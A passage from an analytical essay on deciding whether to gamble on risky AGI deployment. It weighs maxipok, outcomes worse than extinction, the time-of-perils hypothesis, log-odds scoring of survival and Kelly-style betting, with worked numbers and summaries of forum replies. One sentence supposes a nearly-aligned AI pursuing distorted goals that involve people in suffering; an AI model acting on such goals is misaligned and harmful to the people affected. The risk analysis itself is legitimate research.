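Alternatively, value may have a ceiling. A society of a hundred billion free and happy people may already have much of the value any future could have. If so, most futures in which humanity survives would be close to the ceiling. But suffering doesn't seem to have a corresponding limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously in value.

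The best use of resources might also be more than a thousand times better than almost any other, which would make ordinary good futures nearly worthless by comparison. The critique leaves this open. Even if so, different groups may control different parts of space. If groups with a tenth of the resources used them in the best way, the future would have about a tenth of its greatest possible value, an intermediate outcome.

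A defender of maxipok could still argue that lesser changes fade, while extinction is permanent. According to the critique, however, AGI could make institutions and values permanent too. That is plausible, and it means a deployment this century could have effects lasting enough to make the quality of survival matter.

Bostrom said that maxipok is at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". One commenter on a forum summary of the critique used this to defend maxipok, arguing that a rule of thumb can fail in some examples and still give better answers than any other rule people could follow. The commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, under which most permanent changes that predictably worsen the future would leave it less than a tenth as good. People following maxipok would already avoid those changes, because they would count as existential catastrophes.

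This is the best defence of the rule, and it works better for setting general priorities than for judging a particular plan. A future worth 30% as much as the alternative falls outside the weaker form of Dichotomy, and people comparing two specific options can try to estimate V₁ and V₀ directly. But those estimates will be rough, and agreeing that everyone should survive is easier than agreeing on what a good future would be. Another commenter made this point about the United States, China and Russia, and worried that abandoning maxipok would lead people toward pivotal acts.

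Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers how to define the outcomes that maxipok is meant to avoid. Counting only extinction is too narrow, because a permanent world dictatorship might be about as bad. One definition she considers is an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, but "large" has no exact threshold. If losing 70% counts as large, the plan in the example cannot lead to an OK outcome, so maxipok rules it out. If losing 70% doesn't count, maxipok favors the same plan, because a 2% chance of an OK outcome is better than a 1% chance. Expected value instead falls gradually as the future gets worse.

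### Outcomes worse than extinction

A failed deployment might leave something worse than an empty world. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a future in which the resources of the solar system sustain vast numbers of beings in extreme suffering. Let survival be worth 1, extinction 0 and such an outcome −w, and suppose that the plan raises its probability by u. Deploying is better when

**q − s > u × w**.

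If the plan raises the chance of survival by two percentage points and adds a 1% chance of the terrible outcome, the gain disappears once w reaches 2, meaning the terrible outcome is twice as bad as survival is good. If w is 10, the plan is worth eight points less than waiting. An all-or-nothing plan that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 5% and adds the same 1% chance of the terrible outcome is better than waiting only if w is below 4.

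Few people will agree on w. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that it could be astronomically large if value has an upper limit but no lower limit. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and suffering could fill all of them. If one happy solar system is already close to the best possible outcome, even a chance of about one in 10²² of that much suffering would make survival bad on average. The critique treats this as a problem for the idea of an upper limit, not as a reason to want extinction. Anyone who thinks happiness and suffering matter equally at every scale will get a much smaller w.

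Greaves notes that people also disagree about how bad extinction is. Someone who gives strong priority to reducing suffering may not think extinction is terrible, and some people think it would be good for other species. On such views, doom doesn't have a value of zero, and a greater chance of human survival may not be an improvement.

The default may also lead to outcomes worse than extinction, so the decision depends on how much deployment changes their probability. If one doom in a hundred is worse than extinction whether or not people deploy, the all-or-nothing plan slightly lowers the risk of such outcomes, because it lowers the chance of doom from 99% to 95%. The plan raises that risk if a large enough share of its failures are worse than extinction. An AI with no interest in people has little reason to keep them alive in misery, whereas one that its developers got almost right might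 have goals that involve people in some distorted way. Work that makes a plan more likely to succeed could therefore also make its failures worse. Nobody has data on how often this would happen, but an advocate who estimates only q ignores the possibility.

### When the danger continues after success

The size of the future also depends on whether humanity stays safe. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, challenges the common assumption that reducing risk is more valuable when the risk is high. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski, in which each century that humanity survives is worth 1 and the chance of doom in every century is d.

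1. Humanity has a chance of 1 − d of surviving the first century, (1 − d)² of surviving the second, and so on. The expected number of centuries is the sum of these chances, which is (1 − d)/d.
2. Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from d to (1 − f)d, and leave later risks unchanged. This raises the chance of surviving the first century by fd.
3. Someone who survives the first century gets its value, 1, and then faces the same future again, worth (1 − d)/d. Together these are worth 1/d.
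4. The reduction is therefore worth fd × 1/d = **f**.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the per-century risk is 1% or 50%. When the risk is higher, halving it raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

| Chance of doom in each later century | Expected centuries after success |
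|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

The level of later risk makes no difference to whether a long shot is worthwhile if the plan and waiting lead to equally dangerous futures and the plan does no other harm. But ordinary harms are negligible only if the future is likely to be long. Suppose carrying out the plan would start a war that destroys a fifth of a century's value. If later risk is 1% a century, the plan needs to raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points to make up for the war. If later risk is 20% a century, it needs to raise it by five points, so a plan that improves survival from 1% to 5% is not worthwhile.

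A difference in later risk between the two options can also reverse the choice. Suppose the plan has a 5% chance of stopping rival AI projects but leaves a world with a 10% chance of doom each century. Waiting has a 1% chance of leading to a careful civilisation with a 1% chance of doom each century. The plan is worth 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 expected centuries, and waiting is worth 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, even though the plan makes immediate survival five times as likely.

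Many people who think existential risk is high also expect it to fall to a very low level soon. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and argues that the evidence for it is weak. An aligned superintelligence might end the period of danger by preventing later catastrophes. A pivotal act that only destroyed chips could do so only if people used the extra time to make the world safer.

Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes a critic who replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. A 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. If success has a 1% chance of bringing a million centuries and otherwise brings four, the average is about 10,004 centuries. In the war example, the plan would then need to raise the chance of survival by only 0.002 percentage points.

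The arithmetic is correct, but anyone who relies on it has to defend the 1%, since nearly all the value comes from it. The arithmetic also doesn't show that deploying is better than waiting. If survival by either route has the same 1% chance of leading to a million centuries, the large number multiplies both sides, and the choice depends on which route is more likely to end the danger.

When the size of a constant extinction risk is uncertain, lower estimates have more influence on how long humanity can expect to survive, because they allow a much longer future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, considers the annual risk of 0.1% used by the economist Nicholas Stern, and Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that this is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect about 1,000 more years at 0.1% a year, and about 10,000 at 0.01%. Someone who finds both figures equally credible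 should expect about 5,500 years, the same as with a constant risk of about 0.018%, which is much closer to the lower figure.

### Measuring survival in log odds

Some people prefer to measure humanity's progress in log odds, the scale used in the ten-plans example. With logarithms to base 2, a chance p has log odds of log₂(p/(1 − p)) bits, so doubling the odds adds one bit. A 1% chance has log odds of about −6.6 bits.

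| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1% to 4% | 3 | 2.04 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (November 2021) considered such a scale for extinction risk. Its author wanted a unit always worth the same amount of resources, but wasn't sure that log odds met this requirement. Log odds are convenient when extinction requires several defences to fail. The probability of extinction is then the product of the chances of each failure, given the earlier ones. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so when the total risk is small, a given improvement to any one defence adds a fixed amount to the score.

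Yudkowsky proposed the same unit for humanity's chance of survival in April 2022, in the post that also argued against desperate schemes. He thought survival so unlikely that doubling its chance would still leave it near zero, which makes it hard to stay motivated. On a log-odds scale, that doubling is one bit of progress. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, that log odds are the thing to maximise, but its author found Yudkowsky's phrase "dying with dignity" demotivating.

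Log odds can also help people who disagree about the probability of doom discuss the same piece of work. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an alignment breakthrough that lowers an optimist's estimate of doom from 20% to 10% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. The optimist's log odds of survival rise by 1.17 bits and the pessimist's by 1.01, so they nearly agree about how much the breakthrough helps, even though one estimate of doom halved and the other barely changed. Another commenter compared the breakthrough to learning the first digit of a combination lock, which is worth about 3.3 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten, although the chances of then opening the lock are very different.

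A third commenter described a model in which this agreement is exact. In the model, humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds an unknown threshold T. The expected quality is M, and the actual quality varies randomly around it, following a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with a spread of k. The probability of survival is then 1/(1 + e^(−(M − T)/k)), and its natural log odds are (M − T)/k. Raising M by one unit adds 1/k to the log odds, wherever the threshold is. The gain would not be constant with another distribution, and nobody knows which one fits alignment research.

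### When log odds change the decision

Log odds always rise with probability, so when each option has one settled probability, both scales rank the options the same way. A plan with a 4% chance of survival is better than a default with a 1% chance on either scale. The rankings can differ when someone is uncertain about the probability and averages over its possible values.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared a flat 0.5% chance of human survival with a lottery equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance.

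| Option | Average chance of survival | Average log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Even lottery between 0.1% and 1% | 0.55% | −8.30 bits |
| Flat 0.5% | 0.50% | −7.64 bits |

The lottery gives humanity the better chance of surviving, but the flat option has the higher average log odds, because on that scale the 0.1% result is further below the flat option than the 1% result is above it. The lottery's average log odds equal those of a flat chance of about 0.32%.

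This violates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Under that theory, the order in which uncertainty resolves shouldn't matter by itself, so an even lottery between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival is equivalent to a 0.55% chance. Someone who calculates the log odds of that 0.55% before the lottery gets −7.50 bits and prefers the lottery to a flat 0.5% chance, but someone who averages the log odds of the two possible results gets −8.30 bits and prefers the flat 0.5%.

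The same problem makes learning look harmful. Suppose humanity has a 0.55% chance of survival, and a free test will show whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%. The test doesn't change the danger and might help people choose what to do, yet seeing the result lowers the log odds by 0.8 bits on average. People trying to maximise this average might avoid finding out how bad their position is. Above 50% the distortion reverses, so learning whether an apparent 99.45% chance is really 99% or 99.9% seems to gain 0.8 bits, even if nobody can use the information.

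A long shot can score worse than waiting on this measure even when q is greater than s. In the earlier example, a plan had a 17% chance of success if its method was sound and a 1% chance otherwise, which averaged 5%. Its average log odds equal those of a flat chance of about 2.1%, so it would score below a default of 4%. The results are stranger if people average the log odds after the plan has worked or failed. Certain doom has log odds of minus infinity, so any failure that makes doom certain outweighs every finite gain. This average would rule out every plan with even a tiny chance of immediate doom, including one with a 99% chance of success, unless waiting scored just as badly.

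Maximizing average log odds can also favor different projects than maximizing the probability of survival. Suppose a pessimist thinks their model is 90% likely to be right, and gives humanity a 1% chance of survival if it is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. One project adds one bit of log odds, doubling the odds of survival, only if the model is right. Another adds one bit only if the model is wrong.

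| Project | Average gain in bits | Average gain in survival |
|---|---|---|
| Helps if the pessimist is right | 0.9 | 0.9 points |
| Helps if the pessimist is wrong | 0.1 | 1.7 points |

The first project has nine times the average gain in bits, but the second adds almost twice as much to the chance of survival, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose the second. The rankings differ because one bit adds less than one percentage point to a 1% chance of survival and nearly 17 points to a 50% chance.

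### The comparison with a gambler's bankroll

A reply in the same discussion accepts survival probability as the final goal but defends log odds as a guide to what to do next. It compares humanity's chances to the money a gambler has available to bet.

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even money, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. *The Kelly Criterion* explains that staking everything each time maximises expected wealth. After ten rounds, average wealth is 6.2 times the starting sum, but the gambler has lost everything unless all ten tosses were heads, and the chance of that is 0.6%. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, showed how to choose the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. Here that stake is 20% of the gambler's current wealth. With six heads in ten tosses, the gambler finishes with 22% more than at the start. This stake maximises the average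 logarithm of wealth.

People who expect many chances to improve humanity's odds should avoid risking doom for any one of them. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and a risky plan has a 51% chance of doubling the odds of survival and a 49% chance of causing doom. If nothing else will improve the odds, the plan raises the chance of survival from 1% to 1.01%. But if people will later get seven safe opportunities to double the odds, humanity's chance of survival is about 56% if they refuse the plan and 37% if they accept it. Refusing is better even with only two later opportunities.

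The better choice in this example follows from the ordinary probability of survival, once people count what they could do later. Log odds are a short cut to it, because they give credit for an improvement that will become valuable when combined with others. The reply sets three conditions for using them:

- *There will be more opportunities to multiply the odds.* A single improvement from 1% to 2% is worth only one percentage point if nothing follows it.
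- *No later opportunity will add a lump sum of probability.* Suppose a plan will raise the chance of survival to 5% whatever it was before. Doubling the chance from 1% to 2% first achieves nothing if people then carry out that plan.
- *There is enough time to reach the point where further gains in log odds add less and less probability.* If doom arrives after one or two doublings, people may have given up a better gamble for gains they never had time to build on.

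In a discussion of gambling coins to save lives, a commenter on *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* similarly argued that cautious betting beats staking everything only over a very large number of rounds, and that in a ten-round game no strategy beats betting everything each time. A commenter on *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* objected that anyone who adopts Kelly's rule as a goal has simply declared that they value the logarithm of money. A gambler might reasonably value money that way, because extra money is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. That reason doesn't apply to survival, because each added percentage point of survival probability saves the same number of worlds in ten thousand.

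The first condition also creates a difficulty for pessimists. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post replied that people who expect to keep improving the odds should already have raised their estimate. If seven doublings of the odds were certain to come, humanity's chance of survival today would be 56%, not 1%.

A pessimist can answer that the opportunities are unlikely, but that nearly all of humanity's chance of survival depends on them. Suppose the seven doublings have a 1.8% chance of coming, and humanity is doomed otherwise, with or without the risky plan. The chance of survival is then about 1%. Accepting the plan cuts it to about 0.65%, because the plan puts at risk the few worlds in which the later opportunities would have been enough. But if the plan works mainly in worlds where those opportunities never come, it could raise the chance of survival, and counting bits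 would not show that advantage.
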